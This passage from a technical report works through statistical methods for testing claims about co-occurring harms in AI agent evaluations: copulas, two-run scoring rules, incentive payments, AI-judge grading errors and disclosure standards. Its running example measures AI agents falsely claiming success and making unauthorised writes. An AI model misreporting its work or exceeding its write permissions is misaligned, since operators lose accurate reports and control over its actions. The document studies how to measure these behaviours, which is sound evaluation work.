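The third level applies to forecasters who report only the two numbers. An auditor could instead score a report of the entire joint distribution of L and D, but the total score would not separate errors in CoVaR from other errors.

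### Copulas in models of AI risk

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes copulas for modelling AI-related losses that occur together. Perrier argues that most evaluations test AI models in isolation, although a failure in one part of a workflow can cause or worsen failures in others. With a copula, an analyst can replace the loss distribution of one stage when AI takes it over, and separately change the dependence between stages.

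The paper's example is an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. A Gaussian copula with assumed correlations connects these three stages. AI improves typical performance at each stage but adds a small chance of a different, supposedly more extreme outcome. In the simulation, using AI at all three stages gives the lowest 95% VaR for the total cost or delay (30.6, compared with 42.8 without AI). But it also gives the highest expected shortfall, which is the average over the worst 5% of cases (63.1, compared with 50.5 without AI).

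That contrast shows why a single risk figure can mislead, but it is not evidence about real AI systems, because the heavy tail is an assumption. One of the assumptions also seems not to work as intended. When the AI forecaster fails, its errors average 3.7, but its ordinary errors have an average size of about 8, so the "extreme" errors are usually smaller.

Perrier acknowledges the lack of data on AI losses and proposes borrowing a "lookalike" distribution from a comparable process, such as older warehouse machinery. Experts would choose a heavier tail for it, and analysts would update it as data on AI arrive and test whether it still fits. However, the proposed tests check the distribution of each stage separately, so they would not reveal a wrong copula.

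In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that adding up separate failure probabilities misses risks that arise from interactions. They recommend copulas for cascading risks, such as correlated failures across several AI agents. Perrier is a co-author, so their support for copulas is not independent. One of their examples pairs a hardware failure with a software bug, but these are yes-or-no events, for which the copula is not unique.

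They too say that historical data are lacking and that realistic test environments are not feasible. They suggest using structured expert judgment and simulation in the meantime, and call for better methods for dependence and tail risk. They also list the difficulty of choosing an appropriate copula as a drawback.

The choice of copula matters most where data are scarcest. A t-copula with a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom (a setting that controls how common joint extremes are) and a Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.63 give similar results for the worst 5% of runs. Under both, when one severity is in its worst 5%, the other is too about a third of the time. For the worst 0.1%, the figure is about 26% under the t-copula but only 11% under the Gaussian. In 10,000 runs, the expected number of joint extremes is 2.6 under the t-copula and 1.1 under the Gaussian, a difference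 far too small to show which copula is right.

Data on usage costs are much easier to collect than data on harms. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies insurance mathematics to AI subscriptions, where the provider can break down the cost of every prompt into tokens and tool calls. Even there, the tail is partly hidden, because the provider cannot see how much more the heaviest users would have used if they had not hit their usage caps.

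## Can repeated runs or a direct estimate replace the pairing?

The joint and stepwise scores both pair a dependence figure with the two harm rates. This may seem roundabout, since an auditor could estimate the correlation directly by calculating phi from new runs, then see which forecaster came closest.

### Where a direct estimate is enough

A direct estimate works well if every forecaster gives one figure for one fixed population and the auditor has a large sample from it. In the table of 10,000 runs, phi is 0.083. If the runs are independent, its standard error is about 0.012, so a forecast of 0 is almost seven standard errors below the estimate. The auditor doesn't need anyone's forecast of the harm rates, because the auditor can estimate those from the runs too. This doesn't contradict the proof that phi is not elicitable, because the proof concerns penalties that an auditor computes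 from one run at a time and then averages, whereas a direct estimate uses the whole sample at once.

The method fails when the figure changes with the context and each context has only a few runs. Suppose a forecasting program reports a separate phi for each of 5,000 prompts, and the auditor has two runs of each. If half the prompts are routine and half pressured, as before, a program that correctly reports 0 for every prompt would look wrong when compared with the pooled phi of 0.083.

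Calculating phi for each prompt separately doesn't help. With two runs, phi is defined only if each harm occurs in exactly one of them, which happens on about 10% of the pressured prompts and 0.15% of the routine ones. Phi is then 1 if the harms occurred in the same run and −1 if they occurred in different runs. For random pairs of runs from the whole table, these values average 0.33, which is Yule's Q, not the true phi of 0.083. An auditor who scored reports of phi by their squared distance from these values would therefore favor a report of 0.33 over the correct one.

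Evaluators can run a prompt more than twice. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave about 225 prompts to four models and sampled each prompt 20, 50 or 100 times, depending on the temperature (a setting that controls how random the replies are). But even that many runs may not be enough to estimate phi for one prompt. On a routine prompt, where each harm has a rate of 2%, the chance that at least one of the harms never occurs in 20 runs, leaving phi undefined, is 89%. With 100 runs the chance is still 25%. On a pressured prompt, phi is almost always defined after 20 runs, but its standard error is about 0.22.

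### Scoring two runs at once

An auditor can avoid estimating anything for a single prompt by using a penalty that takes two runs as its input. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues introduced this idea, which they call multi-observation elicitation, with the variance as their main example. If y₁ and y₂ are independent outcomes from the same distribution, half their squared difference has the variance as its mean. The penalty

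(v − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²

is therefore strictly consistent for a reported variance v.

In the earlier example, one system never falsely claims success and the other always does, so two runs of the same system never differ. But two runs from an even pool of both systems differ half the time, so half their squared difference averages 0.25, the correct variance of the pool. Because two runs from the pool can come from different systems, their joint distribution is not a mixture of the distributions for two runs of the same system, and the mixture test no longer rules out a score once there is a second outcome.

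Casalaina-Martin and colleagues prove that the same method works for any sum of products of averages, as long as each factor in a product has its own separate run. They also extend it to ratios of such sums. They do not discuss co-occurring harms, and no published source appears to give the scores below, but the scores can be derived from their result in a few lines.

For the covariance of two harms, take two independent runs and let

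C = (X₁ − X₂)(Y₁ − Y₂).

Multiplying this out gives X₁Y₁ + X₂Y₂ − X₁Y₂ − X₂Y₁. The first two products each have a mean of j, the joint rate. The last two each combine results from different runs, so each has a mean of pq. The mean of C is therefore 2(j − pq), and the mean of C/2 is the covariance. An auditor can score a reported covariance r with (r − C/2)².

C is 1 if one run has both harms and the other has neither, −1 if one run has only X and the other only Y, and 0 otherwise. In the 10,000-run table, 3.2% of pairs have the value 1 and 1.6% have the value −1. Half the difference between these shares is 0.0081, which is the table's covariance.

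Yule's Q uses the same two kinds of pairs and equals the share of them with the value 1 minus the share with the value −1. The auditor ignores all other pairs and scores a reported Q by its squared distance from C. In the table, about 4.8% of the pairs are of these two kinds, and two thirds of those have the value 1, so Q is 0.33. The odds ratio can be scored the same way because an auditor can convert it to Q.

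Several other measures have multi-run scores too. In the table below, C′ is the value of C for a third and fourth run.

| Figure | Runs per penalty | Penalty for a report of r |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 2 | (r − C/2)² |
| Yule's Q | 2 | C²(r − C)² |
| Lift | 2 | r²X₁Y₂ − 2rX₁Y₁ |
| Cohen's kappa | 2 | r²[X₁(1 − Y₂) + Y₁(1 − X₂)] − 2rC |
| Phi squared | 4 | r²(X₁ − X₂)²(Y₃ − Y₄)² − 2rCC′ |

The last three penalties can be negative, which doesn't matter because only differences between forecasters count. They have the standard form for a ratio, in which r² multiplies an estimate of the denominator and 2r an estimate of the numerator. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) uses this form for the Gini coefficient of inequality, which is half the average income gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by the average income. (Casalaina-Martin and colleagues print one penalty of this kind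 with its signs reversed, so that the truth gets the worst expected score.)

Phi is harder to score because its formula contains a square root. Four runs are enough to score its square, but the square doesn't show whether the dependence is positive or negative. The method also doesn't cover Cole's coefficient, which depends on which harm is rarer, or mutual information, which involves logarithms. Adding runs doesn't always help. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues construct a smooth summary of three outcomes that, under their smoothness conditions, can't be scored by itself with any finite number of observations.

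With Yule's Q, a score that uses two runs can rank forecasters on dependence whatever their harm rates, which a score that uses a single run could not do. The logarithmic score for the whole table ranked the evaluator who missed the dependence above the one with the right phi and the wrong harm rates. If the auditor splits 10,000 new runs into 5,000 pairs, the two-run score puts the evaluator with the right phi ahead by about three standard errors on average, because that evaluator's implied Q is 0.30, close to the true 0.33, while the other's is 0.

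The drawback is that most pairs don't count towards Q. If each harm has a rate of 1% and the odds ratio is 2, only about 6 in 10,000 do.

### Which runs to compare

A two-run score assumes that both runs come from the same population, and the auditor has to decide what that population is. In the routine and pressured runs, there are three ways to choose a pair:

- If both runs are routine or both are pressured, C/2 averages 0.
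- If one is routine and the other is pressured, C/2 averages 0.0162, because the pressured run is more likely to have each harm.
- If both come from the whole pool at random, half the pairs are of each kind, and C/2 averages 0.0081.

The choice of which runs to pair can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose one reports a covariance of 0 for every prompt and the other reports 0.0081 for every prompt. With two runs for each of 5,000 prompts, comparing runs of the same prompt favors the first forecaster by 2.5 standard errors on average. Comparing random pairs from the same 10,000 runs favors the second by 2.6. Both results are valid, because same-prompt pairs test a claim about what happens on a given prompt, while random pairs test a claim about the whole collection. The auditor should therefore decide how to pair runs before scoring.

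For a single population, the two-run score and the direct estimate agree. If the auditor compares every run with every other, the average of C/2 equals the sample covariance, and the score ranks forecasters by their distance from it. The two-run score is more useful when forecasts differ from prompt to prompt, because it needs only two runs of each prompt and the auditor can average the penalties over thousands of prompts. But prompts with high harm rates dominate a score for Q. In this example, 98.5% of the same-prompt pairs that count come from pressured prompts, so forecasts for routine prompts barely affect the score.

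The two runs must also be independent. A stored reply or an agent's memory of its first attempt could make the second run a copy of the first, and C would then always be 0. Broadwater checked for this and found no duplicated outputs in the first phase of the study, which sampled each prompt 100 times at each temperature. Existing data may be suitable for two-run scores. In Lia and Dipta's test, for example, most models made four attempts at each version of a task, which gives six pairs of runs.

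Real events often happen only once. A bank, for instance, cannot live through the same trading day twice. Frongillo, Mehta and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Observation Regression*, propose grouping outcomes from similar contexts, such as nearby days, and treating them as repeated observations. This assumes that the distribution changes only gradually from one context to the next. For two prompts with harm rates p₁, q₁ and p₂, q₂, the mean of C/2 is the average of their two covariances plus an error of

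½(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂).

If both rates differ by 2 percentage points, the error is only 0.0002. For a routine and a pressured prompt, the error is 0.0162, as shown above.

Similar contexts are also hard to find when many features matter. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of data points needed for one of Frongillo and colleagues' guarantees grows in proportion to the number of groups when contexts differ in one feature, but with the cube of that number when they differ in five. They prove that some increase of this kind is unavoidable. Prompts differ in far more than five ways, so an auditor who can run the same prompt twice should do that rather than look for similar prompts.

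Where grouping works, it can be better than forecasting the separate rates. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues simulated data whose average rises and falls in waves while the variance stays constant. One method fitted straight lines to the average outcome and the average squared outcome, then calculated the variance from them. The other fitted a straight line to half the squared differences between neighboring outcomes. The second method was far more accurate once there was enough data. Harm rates might likewise vary from prompt to prompt in complicated ways while the odds ratio stays roughly constant. A forecaster could then describe the dependence well without being able to predict the rates.

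### Developers with a reason to understate

This section has so far assumed that the auditor has plenty of runs. Often, though, the developer has far more data than the auditor and a commercial reason to report a low figure. Fissler and Hoga call a strictly consistent score a "truth serum" because forecasters paid according to it maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe.

In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) study how little data such a payment needs. In their main example, a drug company has tested a new drug and could falsify the results, while the regulator can test it on only one random patient. One patient is too few to estimate how often the drug works, but the regulator can pay the company 1 − (m − x)², where m is the success rate the company reports and x is 1 if the drug works on the patient and 0 otherwise. The company then expects to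 earn most by reporting its honest estimate. With two patients, the regulator can also elicit the variance of the company's belief, which shows how sure the company is of that estimate. No finite number of patients is enough to elicit the median or mode of the belief.

Azrieli and colleagues prove that an auditor can elicit at most the distribution of outcomes that the other party expects in the auditor's data. For an auditor who checks one new run for two harms, this distribution is the developer's expected two-by-two table. One trusted run is therefore enough to give the developer a reason to report the harm rates and the joint rate honestly, although it cannot verify those rates.

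Real payments would have to be large enough to outweigh the benefit of a false report. Suppose the true joint rate is 2.02% and a developer gains $1,000 for every percentage point it takes off the reported figure. The auditor deducts $10 million times the squared error, averaged over the auditor's runs, and pays a fixed fee to cover what an honest developer would expect to lose. The developer's most profitable report, on average, is then 1.52%. With a multiplier of $100 million, it is 1.97%. More runs would make the payment vary less but would not change either report, because the expected penalty stays the same. With one run and the smaller multiplier, a developer that reported 1.52% would face a deduction of about $9.7 million if both harms occurred and about $2,300 otherwise.

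Azrieli and colleagues find that errors in the data matter less for incentives than for estimation. Suppose a grading program replaces its verdict with a random one in 10% of runs. An auditor who knows this error rate can keep the same incentives, and so elicit the same information, by changing payments of $1 and $0 to about $1.06 and −$0.06. This may be impossible if payments can't be negative. According to *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), even a bounded mean, which can normally be scored with one observation, can require two when payments have to meet several such restrictions at once.

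Azrieli and colleagues show that an auditor can elicit the covariance of someone's beliefs about two unknown parameters, using one observation related to each. If the parameters are the rates of two harms, this covariance can be completely different from the covariance of the harms themselves. A developer who is certain that the 10,000-run table is correct has no doubt about either harm rate, so the covariance of its beliefs is 0, while the covariance of the harms is 0.0081. Another developer might think it equally likely that all the new runs will be routine or that all will be pressured. The covariance of its beliefs about the two harm rates is 0.0081, although it expects the harms to be independent in either case.

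If only one run is scored, this second developer's honest report is the average of the routine and pressured tables, because it doesn't know which kind of run it will get. That average is the same as the 10,000-run table, so its phi is 0.083. With two runs from the same deployment, the developer's best report for the covariance is 0, because it expects both runs to be routine or both to be pressured. Two-run scores can therefore separate dependence between harms from uncertainty about which population the runs will come from.

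### Calibration with a second number

An auditor may want to check whether a program's figures can be taken at face value, rather than ranking the program against a rival. Noarov and Roth proved that calibration checks generally fail for figures that are not elicitable. They also proved that if one figure is elicitable, and a second becomes elicitable once the first is known, then under some further conditions a program can learn to forecast both so that the pair is calibrated. The mean and the variance are such a pair.

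The check groups cases in which the program reported the same mean and variance. If it grouped by variance alone, it would pool the system that never falsely claims success with the one that always does.

For two harms, the covariance can be paired with the rate of just one of them, X, because pooling contexts with the same rate of X adds nothing to the covariance. A program passes the check if it correctly reports a covariance of 0 on both routine and pressured prompts, with a rate of X of 2% on the routine ones and 20% on the pressured ones. Phi must be paired with both harm rates. Noarov and Roth's theorem covers only two numbers at a time, but a correct program still passes if the auditor groups runs by all three.

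Noarov and Roth also give a method for producing such forecasts. It rounds them to a grid of m values, corrects the first number wherever it is wrong, then corrects the second given the first, and repeats. The guaranteed upper limit on the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, but the number of corrections could grow with the fourth power of m.

A program can pass the check without distinguishing routine prompts from pressured ones. For example, one that reports a rate of 11% and a covariance of 0.0081 for every prompt is calibrated for the whole pool. Noarov and Roth therefore use a stricter requirement called multicalibration, under which the forecasts must also be calibrated within groups chosen in advance. The program in the example would fail if the routine prompts were one of those groups.

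An auditor with repeated runs can check reported covariances without any harm rates. The auditor takes all the prompts with a reported covariance of 0, averages C/2 over pairs of runs of the same prompt, and sees whether the result is close to 0. This does not contradict Noarov and Roth's negative result, because their check pools outcomes from different contexts before calculating the figure.

### When pairing is still necessary

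Pairing a dependence figure with the harm rates is one of several remedies. An auditor needs it most when forecasts vary with the context and each context occurs only once, as with much real-world use. Repeating a user's request to an agent may send the same email or payment twice, and a simulated repeat may not reproduce the original conditions. A joint score avoids these problems because it needs only the original run.

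An auditor can score Yule's Q or the covariance alone in a test suite, where runs are easy to repeat. But an operator who needs the joint rate also needs either the harm rates or a forecast of the joint rate itself.

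## What must a report publish for its dependence claim to be tested?

Two reports can give the same correct dependence figure but differ greatly in how well they predict new runs. Suppose three developers forecast how often false claims of success (X) and unauthorised writes (Y) will occur in a new test. The 10,000 new runs then match the earlier table, with each harm occurring in 11% of runs and both occurring in 2.02%.

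### Three reports on the same runs

Reports A and C give the same figures as the two evaluators in the earlier examples, and B is new. The penalties are the squared errors from the stepwise score.

| Report | Harm rates | Phi | Joint rate | Penalty for the rates | Penalty for the joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 0 | 1.21% | 0.1958 | 0.01986 |
| B | 15% | 0.083 | 3.30% | 0.1990 | 0.01996 |
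| C | 11% | 0.083 | 2.02% | 0.1958 | 0.01979 |

Report A beats B on both penalties, although B has exactly the right phi and A misses the dependence completely. B does worse because of its harm rates. At 15% each, even independent harms would coincide in 2.25% of runs, already more than the true 2.02%, and the dependence adds about another percentage point. As before, C ties with A on the rates and beats it on the joint rate. Ranking the reports by phi alone would tie B with C and put A last.

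The ranking also depends on the prompts. If 70% of the new runs were pressured instead of half, each harm would have a rate of 14.6% and the joint rate would be 2.81%. Report B would then beat C on both penalties, although neither report had changed and phi would be 0.055, which neither of them gave. But if C had published separate counts for routine and pressured runs, an auditor could reweight them:

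0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 0.04% = 2.81%.

This matches the new joint rate exactly, so the forecast was wrong only about the mix of prompts.

### How many runs the comparison takes

Under squared error, the forecast closer to the observed rate scores better. The midpoint between A's 1.21% and C's 2.02% is 1.615%, so C scores better than A if at least 162 of 10,000 runs contain both harms. At C's rate, the expected number is 202, with a standard error of about 14.

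An auditor usually wants more than a narrow win. Suppose the true joint rate is j, one report gives exactly that rate, and the other differs from it by d. For an 80% chance that a two-sided test at the 5% level will favour the correct report, the number of independent runs must be about

n = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² j(1 − j) / d².

For C against A, this gives about 9,500 runs. Showing only that A is wrong takes about a quarter as many, because the observed rate then has to be clearly above 1.21% rather than the midpoint.

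Testing claims about rarer harms takes far more runs. Two independent harms with rates of 2% coincide in 0.04% of runs, or about four times in 10,000. If the true joint rate is twice that, about eight coincidences are likely in 10,000 runs, but independent harms would also produce eight or more about 5% of the time. Distinguishing a reported joint rate of 0.08% from one of 0.04% would take about 157,000 runs.

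Repeated runs of the same prompt add less information than runs of new prompts. If the auditor draws prompts at random and runs each one m times, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt in whether both harms occur. In the 10,000-run example, ρ is about 0.02, so the auditor needs about 10,000 runs at four runs per prompt and about 28,000 at 100 runs per prompt.

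The choice of score also affects how many runs are needed to separate A from C, and it can decide a close result. About 5,900 runs are enough with the logarithmic score for the whole two-by-two table. If 160 of the 10,000 new runs contained both harms, A would win under squared error for the joint rate, but C would win under the logarithmic penalty for the same rate.

Official guidance already recommends this kind of planning for other tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to use power analysis, the calculation above. The guidance mostly covers tests of capability and leaves out tests of AI agents and of how likely models are to behave in certain ways, although the same statistics apply to them.

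### When the grader creates the dependence

The comparison so far assumes that every flag is correct. But the grader is often another language model, known as an AI judge, and its mistakes can occur together even when the harms do not.

Suppose that the harms are independent, that each occurs in 11% of runs, and that the grader is right in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, chosen at random, a bad overall impression leads it to flag both harms. It will flag both in about 220 of 10,000 runs, although only 121 contain both. Phi between the flags is 0.075, almost as high as in the original table, and C beats A even though A is right.

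A grader can also hide dependence, for example by stopping at the first harm it finds. If it records only one harm in 81 of the 202 runs that contain both, missing each harm equally often, phi falls from 0.083 to about 0.01.

Unrelated errors weaken a correlation but cannot create one. Sensitivity is the share of real harms that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. If the errors on X and Y are unrelated, the covariance between the flags is the true covariance multiplied by

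(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

for each harm. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% for both, phi in the 10,000-run table falls from 0.083 to 0.040. The joint rate rises from 2.02% to 2.21% because of the false alarms, so the same grader makes one co-occurrence figure too low and the other too high.

Epidemiologists have studied this problem for longer. In *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*, Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold (2020) call errors in two variables dependent if, given the true values of both, an error in one changes the probability of an error in the other. In their data on 33,007 heart attack patients, the odds ratio between taking statins and having another heart attack within a year was 0.509. After they added simulated errors to both variables, it was 1.031, which indicates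 almost no association.

They then tried to correct the errors. Correcting only the errors about second heart attacks gave an odds ratio of 0.934. Correcting the errors in both variables together gave 0.573, which matched the correct value after adjusting for differences between the patients. This required accurate records for about 30% of the patients. For AI harms, checking the grader on one harm at a time may likewise not be enough. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) reports that classification errors can even reverse the sign of an association.

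### How AI judges make mistakes

The closest evidence on AI judges comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score essays on several criteria and measured halo, the tendency of one overall impression to affect every score. Halo was measured as the correlation left between a judge's scores after adjusting statistically for essay quality and the judge's strictness. When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls by default to reduce halo.

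Human graders might not solve the problem. Sunkavalli measured halo in AI judges and two trained people grading the same essays, and no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the results depend heavily on the statistical model.

A majority vote among several judges helps less than one would expect from the number of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models how one sentence relates to another, for example by following from it or contradicting it, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation (phi) between two judges' errors was 0.391. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

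Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average phi. Nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies the same formula to 21 combinations of models and instructions for labelling online products, and finds about 2.6 effective votes. The errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli also publishes each judge's error rate, from 28% to 36%, so a reader can work out that phi could have been at least 0.84 for any pair.

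These two studies show that different judges make mistakes on the same items. They do not measure how often one judge wrongly flags two harms in the same run, the error that creates false dependence. Sunkavalli's halo result is closer, but it concerns essay scores rather than harm flags.

Any grading error is more serious when harms are rare. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared AI graders with people on 1,250 replies from AI models, each checked for four categories of harm. People found about 146 harmful cases among the 5,000 decisions. A grader based on GPT-5 found 70 of them and raised 233 false alarms, yet its accuracy was 93.4% because most replies were harmless.

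Suppose a grader with these error rates checked for two independent harms that each occur in 2% of runs. Even if its errors on the two harms were unrelated, it would flag both in about 32 of 10,000 runs, when only four contain both. The errors may well be related, because the same passage could cause false alarms in several categories. Nearly half of the errors that Hu and colleagues examined involved educational or explanatory text, and most of the others were reactions to particular words.

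A judge's errors can also be concentrated in a few criteria. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), an LLM judge checked whether answers contained required elements. It marked 10.4% of the absent elements as present but only 0.1% of the present ones as absent. Five of the 130 checklist criteria accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few criteria may remove many errors.

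A high agreement rate does not rule out these problems. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement overstates consistency when one answer is much more common than the other. If a harm occurs in 5% of runs, a judge that never flags it still agrees with a perfect grader in 95% of runs.

Lia and Dipta used a program that reads databases and logs, so an overall impression could not influence it. They report that two AI judges agreed with at least 95% of its flags, and that it classified 21 specially constructed runs correctly. The second check is some evidence against obvious mistakes, but 21 correct results would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%, even if those runs had been a random sample.

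### Correcting the joint rate

For one harm, an auditor can correct the flagged rate with a standard formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from cases that both it and people have labelled. The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in those estimates as well as in the test results.

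For two harms, X and Y, four error rates are enough only if the errors are unrelated. Otherwise the auditor needs to know how often each true combination (both harms, only X, only Y or neither) is flagged as each of the four combinations, which takes 12 separate numbers.

A small random sample will seldom contain the errors that matter. If the grader wrongly flags both harms in 1% of runs, a person has to check about 300 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing this once. Checking every run with both flags and a random sample of the others is more efficient. In the first example above, checking the 220 runs with both flags would show that 99 of them were wrongly flagged. Runs with one flag are also worth checking, because 81 of the 1,877 such runs in the second example contain both harms.

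The error rates may also differ between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. It recommends calibrating error measures separately for each pair of judge and model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says evaluators should justify using one calibration for several models and state which sources of random variation their margins of error cover.

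### More than two harms

Lia and Dipta's program checks seven harms. The full table of their combinations has 128 cells and 127 free probabilities, because the cells add up to 1. The seven harm rates and the joint rates of the 21 pairs account for only 28 of these. The other 99 concern three or more harms at once, and the pair rates do not determine them.

Three harms are enough to show this. In each case below, every harm occurs in 1,000 of 10,000 runs, and every pair occurs together in 100 runs, exactly as independence implies.

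| Case | All three harms | Exactly two | Exactly one | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never all three | 0 | 300 | 2,400 | 7,300 |
| Fully independent | 10 | 270 | 2,430 | 7,290 |
| Never exactly two | 100 | 0 | 2,700 | 7,200 |

Phi is 0 for every pair of harms in all three cases, but the number of runs with all three harms ranges from 0 to 100. A report that listed only pairs would look the same in each case. If all three harms together are the dangerous combination, a developer has to report its rate directly, and an auditor can score it like any other joint rate.

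Testing more harms also makes it easier to find dependence by chance. If all 21 pairs are independent and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, about one will look dependent. Dividing the 5% threshold by 21 guards against this, but it raises the number of runs needed to distinguish C from A from about 9,500 to about 18,000. A developer who names one or two important combinations before the test avoids most of that increase.

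### What a testable report contains

The examples lead to the following list.

| What to publish | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| A definition of each harm and of one data point (a run, a prompt or a model) | Collect new data that measure the same thing |
| The flags for every run, or counts for every combination of harms | Calculate any dependence measure and score the joint rate |
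| The rate of each harm | Tell an error in the rates from an error in the dependence |
| The source of the prompts, the share from each group and the number of runs per prompt | Adjust for a different mix and calculate standard errors |
| The grader's errors on each combination of harms, compared with human labels | Tell related harms from related grading mistakes |
| The score, the combinations to test and the number of runs, all fixed in advance | Rule out a choice made to suit the results |

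Flags for every run are more useful than total counts because they can be matched to show which runs used the same prompt. An auditor needs this to group runs by prompt when computing standard errors and to compare two runs of one prompt. The files would be small. For Lia and Dipta's 202,290 runs, seven flags per run make about 1.4 million yes-or-no values, which fit in less than 200 kilobytes before adding run and prompt labels.

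Suitable formats already exist. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) defines a common record for individual test results and includes software that converts the output of three widely used testing frameworks to this format. Each record can link to the result for one measure. A developer who treats each harm as a separate measure should therefore give every run an identifier, so that readers can see which harms were flagged in the same run.

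The report should also state which population its prompts represent. Hu and colleagues, for example, explain that trained annotators wrote their prompts to cover four categories and four levels of severity, and they warn that the results do not estimate how common harm is in real traffic. A joint rate from such a collection is a valid forecast for similar prompts, but not for ordinary users.

### What disclosure costs

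The main objection to publishing detailed results is that test questions may end up in the training data of later models, and examples of successful attacks may teach others to repeat them. Developers may also lack permission to share the data. Hu and colleagues could not release their labelled conversations and acknowledge that this limits independent checks.

Most of the statistical work needs only the flags, not the text of prompts or replies. A developer could publish the flags with an arbitrary ID number for each prompt and a broad label such as "routine" or "pressured". Outsiders could then check the joint rate, the dependence and the standard errors, but they would need to read the runs to check whether the grader was right.

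An independent evaluator could privately check details that are too sensitive to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, recommends leaving such details out of the public report where necessary and giving them to a third party, such as a government AI safety institute. The public report should then include a statement from that third party. For a dependence claim, the statement could give the grader's error rates for each combination of harms.

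*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that data can be shared openly while protecting against contamination, for example by holding some questions back, restricting access to verified users or releasing data after a fixed delay. It also argues that sharing isn't too much work, because the model's responses already exist and only need to be converted, checked and uploaded. Its own archive contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. But this argument doesn't account for the cost of human labels or for grading each harm in a separate call, which multiplies the number of calls by the number of harms.

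A simpler option is to publish only the probability that at least one harm occurs. An auditor can score this figure without any others, and it reveals little about how a system fails. It is also enough for an operator who would respond to any harm the same way, such as by stopping the agent.

For two harms, this probability also determines the joint rate if the report includes both harm rates:

11% + 11% − 19.98% = 2.02%.

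But the figures have to be precise. If a developer rounds them to 11%, 11% and 20%, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.5%, a range that includes the forecasts of all three reports. Publishing the counts avoids this problem. With three or more harms, subtraction no longer gives the joint rate of any particular pair.

Judging a developer only by the probability of at least one harm can also reward harms that occur together. If two harms each have a rate of 11%, this probability is 22% if they never coincide, 20.79% if they are independent and 11% if they always coincide. The developer would look safest when every failure involved both harms, although such failures can do the most damage.
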